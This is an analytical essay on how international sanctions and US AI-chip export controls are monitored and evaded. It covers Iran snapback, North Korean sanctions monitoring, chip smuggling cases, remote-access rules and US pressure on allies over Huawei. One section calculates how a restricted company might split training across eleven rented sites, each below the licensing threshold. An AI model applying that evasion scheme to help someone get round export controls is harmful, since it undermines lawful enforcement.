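The drafters of resolution 2231 wanted to prevent Russia or China from shielding Iran with a veto, so they had the Council vote on continuing sanctions relief instead of on reimposing sanctions. As UN News (2025) explains, paragraph 11 applied once a party to the agreement notified the Council of a significant breach. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief, or the old sanctions returned automatically, a mechanism known as "snapback". Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, and Russia and China could not block their return because it required no new resolution.

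Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council failed to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension. According to UN records, it lost by nine votes to four, with two abstentions. Both resolutions fell short of the nine votes required to pass, so no veto was needed. The UN Secretariat says the sanctions on Iran returned on 27 September.

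The restored measures included paragraph 8 of resolution 1929 (2010), which bans sales of tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other heavy weapons to Iran. They also included paragraph 17 of resolution 1737 (2006), which calls on states to prevent specialised teaching or training of Iranians in subjects that could contribute to sensitive nuclear work or to missiles for nuclear weapons.

Iran, Russia and China reject all of this. According to the UN's summary of a Council debate in March 2026, Russia argued that the European states and the United States had lost the right to use snapback by breaking the agreement themselves. Tehran Times' *End of the 'unipolar order'* quotes China's ambassador as saying that resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025. The European states had a stronger claim than the United States did when it tried to trigger snapback in 2020. Most Council members, including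 Britain and France, answered then that the United States was no longer a party to the agreement.

Britain regards a sale of heavy weapons to Iran as a breach of binding sanctions, while Russia and China can call the same sale ordinary trade. Better intelligence about the shipment would not settle the dispute. Neither side can use the procurement channel, which ended with snapback according to Western states and with the expiry of resolution 2231 according to Russia and China.

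The 2015 drafters had protected the sanctions from a veto, but not the monitoring. Snapback also restored the sanctions committee and authorised a panel of experts, but members still had to agree on the committee's chair and the panel's experts. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the committee had no chair and could not work. Russia and China had also rejected eight experts whom the UN Secretariat proposed in April 2026. On 17 September they vetoed a resolution, backed by 11 members, to extend the panel's mandate for a year.

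The United States then looked for a way to bypass the Council. Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, reported in October that the United States was seeking a new multilateral monitoring body. NDTV reported in *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) that the model under discussion was a team that willing states had already set up for North Korea.

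### North Korea: arms and specialised teaching

The Council tightened its ban on arms sales to North Korea in stages. Paragraph 8 of resolution 1718 (2006) covered heavy weapons. Paragraph 10 of resolution 1874 (2009) extended the ban to all arms except small arms and light weapons, and paragraph 6 of resolution 2270 (2016) removed that exception.

The Security Council's rules on teaching North Koreans developed in a similar way. Paragraph 28 of resolution 1874 called on states to prevent specialised teaching or training of North Koreans in subjects that could help the country's nuclear and missile programmes. Paragraph 17 of resolution 2270 made this an obligation and gave examples, including advanced physics, aerospace engineering, and "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences". Later in 2016, paragraph 10 of resolution 2321 added advanced materials science and several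 branches of engineering. Paragraph 11 of the same resolution suspended most scientific and technical cooperation with people whom North Korea officially sponsors or who represent it. Medical exchanges were exempt, and other exchanges could go ahead only if the sanctions committee approved them or was notified.

These rules closed a gap in the treaties of 1919 and 1947, which covered Germans who taught abroad but not people who went abroad to learn. They apply both to teaching on a state's territory and to teaching by its nationals anywhere. But a university or visa officer has to decide whether a physics course is advanced enough to be forbidden.

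### The expert panel and its replacement

From 2009 a panel of experts helped the North Korea sanctions committee. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* describes it as eight people, appointed by the UN secretary-general, who analysed information from member states and recommended people and organisations to sanction. The panel published annual reports. It had no right to enter North Korea, so it depended on other governments, commercial records, satellite photographs and visits to cooperative states.

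The Security Council had regularly and unanimously renewed the mandate of its expert panel on North Korea sanctions for 14 years, but Russia vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024. The UN records 13 votes in favour and an abstention by China. The panel ended on 30 April, while the sanctions and the committee overseeing them continued.

Russia's ambassador called the panel biased and accused it of relying on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. He also objected that sanctions on North Korea had no end date. South Korea said Russia had demanded a one-year limit on all of them as a condition of renewing the panel. American and British representatives said Russia vetoed the renewal because it was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine and the panel had begun to report the purchases. South Korea's ambassador also suggested that Russia had used its veto to avoid being caught.

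The complaint about evidence may have some merit, since experts who cannot enter a country have to use incomplete sources. But Russia had voted to renew the panel in earlier years, when it worked under the same constraint. The difference by 2024 was Russia's own trade with North Korea, which makes the Western explanation more convincing.

In October 2024, 11 states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team without seeking the Security Council's approval, so Russia and China could not veto publication of its reports. The members were the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and five European countries. In its first report, in May 2025, the team accused Russia of supplying North Korea with air defence equipment in breach of the arms import ban.

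The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's weakness is that it depends on the governments that run it. Its report *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) draws on information from those governments and on public sources. (The DPRK is North Korea.) The team acknowledges that it cannot independently verify everything the media reported, but expresses high confidence in its conclusions. It gave 35 countries advance notice of its findings and included their replies when they offered substantive new information.

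| Body | What it could see | What it published | How one state could obstruct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq sanctions committee, 1998–2002 | Contracts that governments submitted | Reports to the Council; UN officials issued weekly totals | Any member could hold a contract, until 2002 without limit |
| Iran procurement working group | Proposed sales and the stated use of the goods | Reports through the Joint Commission, with commercial details confidential | Any member could refuse a sale |
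| IAEA in Iran | Nuclear sites and material, while Iran gave access | Findings to its board and the Security Council | Iran could refuse access |
| North Korea expert panel, 2009–2024 | Governments' submissions, public sources and visits to willing states | Annual reports that named states and companies | A permanent member could veto its renewal |
| Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, since 2024 | Members' information and public sources | Reports when its members choose | Outsiders have no veto, but a member can withhold what it knows |

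Resolutions 2375 and 2397 of 2017 required states to stop issuing new work permits to North Koreans, with limited exceptions, and to send workers home by December 2019. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 are still abroad, including 20,000 to 70,000 in China. These wide ranges show how little outsiders can learn about people working in an uncooperative country. The statement also describes a Russian student visa scheme that disguises North Korean labourers, some of whom build military drones in Russia. Visa records are some of the best evidence of what foreigners are doing in a country, but Russia is accused of falsifying them.

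North Korea said that the team had fabricated its September 2026 report, according to Khaleej Times' *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries* (2026). The following month the 11 states and the European Union issued another statement, which welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cyber activity and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). These measures can punish people and companies that depend on Western banks or markets, but the team cannot make a host government send the workers home. By the team's estimate, China repatriated between 10,000 and 20,000 North Koreans from 2023 to 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026.

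## 2022 to 2026: US controls on AI chips bought, smuggled and rented

The American controls on AI chips rest on United States law alone, so Russia and China cannot veto them as they could a UN import ban. No international body checks how the controls work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, decides which sales need a licence and which applications to grant. American investigators look for buyers who never applied.

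### Licences tightened and loosened

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of these rules on 7 October 2022. The rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them, chipmaking equipment and goods for supercomputers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised it a year later.

At first a chip needed a licence only if it both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips, therefore sold versions with slower connections to China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,400, below the new limit, compared with about 15,800 for its H100.

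Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, but by August it had agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales. In December President Donald Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It provided for case-by-case review of applications and capped shipments to China at 50% of the volume going to American customers.

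Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the exporter had to confirm that no banned user would get access to the chips, even remotely. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers for the same purpose.

In 2025 Washington consented to chip sales to China in return for a share of the revenue, much as Britain had consented to Finland's missiles in 1962 in return for a share of the orders. H200 sales did not last long either. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November 2026 that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China.

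### Why American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so a law that applied only to goods leaving American ports would miss them. BIS's foreign direct product rule therefore extends American law to chips made abroad if their makers relied on certain American technology or software, or on equipment derived from them. A factory that sells such a chip to a forbidden buyer can break American law even if the chip never passes through the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS has kept the rule's worldwide reach through its latest revision.

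Some CoCom members thought that similar American claims over re-exported computers infringed their sovereignty. Such claims are easier to enforce for AI chips because few firms can make the chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Each of these firms depends on American suppliers or customers. A bill that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in April would require officials to explain why if they left certain machines off a list of "key chokepoint" chipmaking equipment.

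The United States shares its monopoly on chips and chipmaking tools with other countries, unlike its earlier monopoly on helium. A June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) describes the advantage as belonging to "the United States and its allies". A refusal to sell therefore works only while firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea obey it, and they lose sales each time they do.

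The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to more of the supply chain in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made products. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers chips that a customer designs and orders from a foreign factory. The factory now has to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless it can show otherwise, for instance by establishing that BIS has approved the designer.

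### Smuggled chips

A case that American prosecutors made public in December 2025 shows how smugglers get round a licence requirement. According to CNews' *В США арестовали китайцев за нелегальный вывоз чипов на $160 млн* (2025), prosecutors allege that a network bought H100 and H200 chips through intermediaries and sham buyers, and claimed that the customers were in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand. Workers at American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", a company that prosecutors believe never existed. Toshiba Machine used a similar deception in 1983.

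One Texas businessman and his company had already pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had received more than $50 million from China to finance exports, or attempted exports, worth at least $160 million, or about 5,300 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. The case became public just as Trump was approving sales of the H200, a chip that prosecutors were pursuing people for shipping.

Other alleged schemes are larger. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* reports allegations that intermediaries smuggled $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* mentions a Californian man accused of smuggling more than $300 million of chips, who faces up to 20 years in prison. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that in November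 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said they had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under Trump, over "billions of dollars" of chips.

These cases are not a measure of the whole trade, because they omit undetected smuggling and include accusations that prosecutors have yet to prove. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has forecast that smuggled chips would supply 7% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The prosecutions do little to test that forecast, because prosecutors measure smuggling in dollars and the forecast is a share of China's total advanced compute, which outsiders also have to estimate.

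Analysts could compare a country's chip imports with the capacity of its known data centres and treat the difference as possible smuggling. But some of the missing chips may be in storage or in buildings that analysts haven't found.

### Chips that report where they are

Officials could reduce that uncertainty by tracking the chips. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) says the US government had reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) lists a Senate proposal for the Commerce Department to track AI chips.

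A hidden tracker works until somebody finds it, but a chip could in principle keep reporting its location for as long as it is in use. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in southern Malaysia could answer a server in Singapore in that time. If somebody moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds.

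A prompt reply is good evidence if the key is still secret, but a late one could just mean that the network is slow. The chip's owner could also keep it offline, and an enforcer would then have to decide whether a missing reply was a breach. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, runs data centres in Malaysia and rents out their computing power. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, it emerged in 2023 from an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* relays reports that the Chinese technology company Alibaba lent Megaspeed money in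 June 2024 and is its largest customer.

Critics accuse Megaspeed of sending chips to China, which would have broken American law, and of renting chips held abroad to Chinese companies, which was probably legal at the time. Press accounts have sometimes confused the two. Tom's Hardware says an October 2025 *New York Times* investigation claimed that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion of chips into China. UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國* summarises the same investigation but gives $2 billion as the value of the chips that Megaspeed bought for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia.

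UDN also reports that American officials visited the data centre of a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and found some chips still in their boxes. They suspected that the chips might be on their way to China but had no firm proof. A data centre that was still installing its equipment would also have had boxed chips.

| Question | Allegation | US government's joint statement, November 2026 | Companies' answer |
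|---|---|---|---|
| Did chips go to China? | Officials suspected it, according to press reports | Commerce began investigating possible violations in 2024; the statement announced no charges | Megaspeed denies it; Nvidia says its own review found no evidence |
| Did supplies continue after June 2025? | Speedmatrix received large shipments for eight more months, according to the *New York Times* | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month | Nvidia says it had Commerce's permission |
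| Is Megaspeed really Chinese? | Critics point to its 7Road origins and the Alibaba loan | No finding | Nvidia says it has no Chinese shareholders |

Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to the statement reported in dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police checked Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The agents could inspect the premises because Singapore cooperated, and they would not have had that access in a country that wanted the trade to continue.

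In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, had helped Chinese companies evade American export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Singapore's police were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

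The government opened an investigation in 2024 but had announced no penalty two years later. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that his department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports similar criticism of the department for leaving the company off the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Blacklisting a company requires less proof than convicting it, so weak evidence only partly explains the delay.

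Singapore's home affairs ministry has in turn complained that the US Justice Department and FBI had done little to help its investigations, despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether companies sent servers or chips onward from Malaysia in breach of their declarations.

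### Renting instead of buying

BIS wrote its rules for shipments. They require a licence to export a chip, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia sends its data and programs over the internet and gets a trained model back. The chip does not move or change owner, so the older rules did not clearly cover the rental.

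The October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The rule did not specify whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this created an opening for Chinese companies to have chips delivered to their operations outside China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that such deliveries had required a licence since November 2023. It did not tell data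 centres to stop using the chips they already had.

In November 2026 BIS went further, saying that the 2023 rule had also covered renting where a Chinese company was a data centre's main user. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier projects "contestable", and The Straits Times says such renting had been legal. Congress seems to have thought so too. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The Korea Times quotes the bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, as saying that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access. The bill would have had little purpose if BIS could already stop most such renting.

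For much of 2026, a Chinese buyer of H200s had to screen its remote users, while a data centre in Malaysia could rent newer and faster chips to Chinese companies. Companies that rented also avoided smugglers' fees and the risk of seizure. Singh reports that the Institute for Progress forecast that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, more than four times its forecast for smuggling. The institute published its study in October, before BIS changed the rules.

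### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026. Morrison Foerster confirms that the rule appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and took effect on 19 November. A 90-day period applies only to data centres that were already serving restricted customers, although The Straits Times reported that the rule itself would take effect 90 days after publication. It is an interim final rule, so it is binding while BIS accepts public comments, until mid-January 2027.

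The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips involved. The rule also covers subsidiaries of those companies, wherever they are, and access through intermediaries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips there have not been exported.

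Two or more data centres count as one if they are "linked". According to Morrison Foerster, linked facilities are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be digital, so the buildings may be in different countries.

BIS relies on sellers to do much of the checking. A seller must obtain the data centre's records of its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Sellers therefore cannot protect themselves by not asking. The rule works less well when a customer lies convincingly.

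The rule also applies to chips that a seller delivered lawfully. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an owner needs a new licence if it later starts using the chips to serve restricted customers above the limit. Data centres that were already doing so had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot remove chips from a data centre in Malaysia, but it can refuse to let the owner buy the next generation of chips. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule leaves unclear what happens to a data centre that applies in time and gets no licence.

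A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, countries where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. For other recipients, officials will consider how effective the destination country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

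BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing, which gives their governments a reason to watch their own data centres. Malaysia had already begun to do this. Its trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington wanted assurance that Nvidia chips were going into Malaysian data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysian data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those figures would help show whether the chips are still there, but not who rents them.

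Systems that only recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the exemption does not cover any system that generates new content. A recommender and a chatbot can run on the same chips, so an enforcer would have to know what the customer was running.

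BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS, which must judge the applications, is therefore enforcing a policy that others designed. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

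### What 12 million TPP allows

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The limit of 12 million is therefore equal to about 758 H100s. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 223 of its B300s, would exceed the limit.

Chips rarely run at full speed during training because they spend time waiting for data. At an assumed 40% of full speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and would take about 10.6 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit therefore seems to rule out very large runs at a single site, while leaving restricted companies enough compute to train smaller models or run finished ones.

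Training with numbers that use fewer bits makes the limit less strict. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so its TPP stays the same, but it finishes the work in about half the time.

| Arrangement | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit numbers | With 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One site at the limit | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |
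| Eleven sites at the limit | About 1 year | About 6 months |

The second row assumes that a company can divide the work among eleven sites without losing any speed, which is optimistic. Training normally requires chips to exchange results constantly, but some methods let each site work alone for hours before the sites combine their results. A full copy of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is one terabyte. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes about 13 minutes, which is manageable a few times a day.

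If the eleven sites worked as one, they would probably count as linked and together be far above the limit, but somebody would have to notice the link. Suppose the sites belong to eleven different operators, and the Chinese company rents each through a different subsidiary. Each operator would see one customer below the limit, and each chip seller would see only the records of the data centres it supplies. Only the Chinese company would know that the eleven contracts were for a single training run.

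A site with 758 H100s would not stand out by its power use. At full load, the chips and their cooling draw roughly one megawatt, while BIS guidance of May 2025 had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. A one-megawatt site could occupy part of an ordinary building with many other tenants. Network companies and perhaps American intelligence could see regular transfers between the sites, but encrypted transfers would look much like a company's file backups.

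BIS could find the link by collecting customer records from every seller and searching them for common owners. The rule gives it a basis for demanding those records, but it would find a shared owner only if the sellers had identified that owner correctly. An informer inside the Chinese company might be more useful, as a disgruntled manager may have been in the Toshiba case.

Eleven contracts, eleven sets of paperwork and slower training are a considerable burden for a company that could try to smuggle the chips instead. If the rule makes renting harder, it probably makes smuggling more attractive.

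### What the controls have cost China

Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity in overseas data centres before the rule arrived, according to a report of 12 November cited by The Tech Portal. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as telling investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He expected it to affect the training schedule of Tencent's next models. Alibaba said the rule might affect some of its plans for data centres abroad.

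These statements are somewhat credible because executives seldom volunteer bad news to investors. Neither company quantified the damage, though, and both spoke within days of the announcement. The Institute for Progress's forecast implies that China would lose about a third of the advanced compute it was expected to have at the end of 2027 if all renting stopped and nothing replaced it. The actual loss should be smaller, since the rule permits renting below the limit and BIS may grant licences above it.

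The earlier controls did not stop Chinese AI companies from growing. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in the year to the July–September quarter of 2026, to about $9 billion. In July, Moonshot, another Chinese company, released the model Kimi K3, which Singh describes as a major step towards narrowing the gap between freely downloadable models and the leading American ones.

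That progress is ambiguous evidence about the controls. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. If he is right, Chinese companies could still get American chips, and their models are weak evidence of how China would manage without them.

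China can also withhold critical minerals it supplies, such as gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. Its commerce ministry said that the November rule violated understandings between Trump and President Xi Jinping, and warned of countermeasures. A week later, China extended a suspension of its own mineral controls. Hindustan Times interprets the extension as a sign that Beijing was holding back while it dealt with Trump directly. Washington still has a reason to be cautious about enforcement, because China could withhold the minerals.

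China could best escape the controls by making its own chips, but BIS restricts both the equipment its factories need and the foreign factories that could make Chinese designs. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, under the November rule, these foreign factories need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised.

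Chinese companies are nonetheless producing their own AI chips. In September 2026 Alibaba's chief executive called the company's new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China, which leaves open how it compares with Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. That would be a much better test of Chinese hardware than the models of 2026. Most other large Chinese companies still train on Nvidia's chips and depend on its CUDA software, so to switch they would have to rewrite their programs as well as replace the chips.

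## 2019 to 2026: states pressed or bound not to buy from a rival

American chip controls limit what China can buy. Since 2019 the United States has also tried to limit what other countries buy from China, first telecoms equipment and later AI chips. Finland accepted a similar restriction in its 1947 peace treaty, after losing a war. Most of the countries the United States has pressed since 2019 are its allies or trading partners, and few have signed a binding promise.

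### Huawei and the 5G networks

The Chinese company Huawei is the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. By late 2018 American officials were urging allies to keep it out of their new 5G mobile networks, because Beijing might use the equipment to spy on them or shut the networks down. Australia had already excluded Huawei that August.

The US threats concerned intelligence and military cooperation. In February 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned in Budapest that Huawei equipment would make it harder for American forces and agencies to work with countries that used it. The next month the American ambassador in Berlin wrote that the United States might share less intelligence with Germany if it allowed Huawei equipment. In 2020 the State Department grouped willing governments and companies into a "Clean Network", which by the department's count had more than 50 member countries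 at the end of the year. Membership created no enforceable duty. Poland signed a declaration with the United States on trustworthy 5G suppliers in 2019, but five years later it still had no law to exclude untrustworthy ones.

In January 2020, despite months of American warnings, Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners, decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. In May, BIS restricted foreign factories from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. Britain reversed its decision in July, banning new purchases of Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and ordering operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Britain's cyber security agency explained that the American restriction would force Huawei to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, which Britain could not be confident of vetting. In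 August, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced tighter limits and blacklisted another 38 Huawei affiliates (*Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*).

The United States changed Britain's mind mainly through chip restrictions that damaged the seller's product. The restrictions may not have been decisive, because other things had also changed since January, including a rebellion in the governing party and China's treatment of Hong Kong. But the warnings about intelligence had not been enough on their own.

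Those warnings were hard to believe, since the United States would also have lost what it learned from Britain or Germany if it shared less with them. There is no public sign that Washington carried out the threat against Germany. Huawei supplied 59% of Germany's 5G radio equipment in 2022, according to the Danish consultancy Strand Consult. In 2024 German operators agreed to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and to replace Chinese management software elsewhere by the end of 2029. Much of the Chinese hardware on masts and rooftops could stay.

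Compliance was fairly easy to check without an international inspector. A country has only a few mobile operators, which announce their main suppliers and need thousands of sites, so consultants could estimate Huawei's share of each national network. Britain's telecoms regulator can also demand information from operators. But an AI data centre has no comparable network of visible sites, and its owner may never say which chips it uses.

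China pressured the same buyers. After Sweden banned Huawei in October 2020, the Swedish company Ericsson's share of a large Chinese 5G contract fell from about 11% to about 2%. A government choosing between suppliers had to consider which of the two powers was more likely to punish it.

### G42 and the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) rejected one American offer of this kind. In 2020 the United States agreed to sell it 50 F-35 fighters and other arms for about $23 billion, but American officials worried about Huawei's role in Emirati mobile networks. The UAE suspended talks on the sale in December 2021, complaining about the cost and about limits on how it could use the aircraft, and kept its Huawei networks.

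AI chips gave Washington more influence over G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Early in 2024 its investment fund said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

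The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security and the use of the technology, but the full terms are not public. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties if G42 broke its commitments and could enforce them through arbitration in London. An arbitrator can therefore rule on a breach, but only if a party brings a case. Washington can act more quickly by refusing the next chip licence, without having to prove a breach to an arbitrator.

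The United States has attached conditions to later chip sales. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. These requirements mainly protect American chips from diversion and do not amount to a promise to buy nothing from China, which neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has made publicly.

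G42's decision was also much easier to carry out than removing Huawei from the UAE's phone network, which Washington had wanted in 2021. G42 could replace its own servers and sell the shares it held, but replacing a national phone network would have taken years and interrupted service. The UAE got American chips for its AI company while its phone operators went on using Huawei.

### The warning about Huawei's Ascend chips

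In May 2025 the United States tried to discourage buyers everywhere from purchasing Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and warned that its list was incomplete.

American law does not normally govern a Malaysian company's purchase of a Chinese chip, so BIS relied on how the chip was made. A Chinese designer sends its files to a factory, which sends back finished chips. BIS argued that one or both steps probably required an American licence under the foreign direct product rule, because they relied on American technology. If nobody obtained the required licence, the chip is the product of a violation. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item they know is connected with such a violation.

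The argument depends on the user's knowledge, but users will find it hard to plead ignorance now that BIS has told "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad" that these chips are presumed unlawful. The buyer is supposed to ask its supplier for proof that both steps had permission. Penalties include prison, fines and the loss of the right to receive American exports. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test what it can do.

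The department's first press statement went further, saying that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke American export controls. The Japan Times reports that the department later replaced this with a warning about "the risks of using PRC advanced computing ICs", meaning Chinese AI chips. It also reports that Beijing accused Washington of undermining recent trade talks in Geneva. China had also objected through official channels, according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster.

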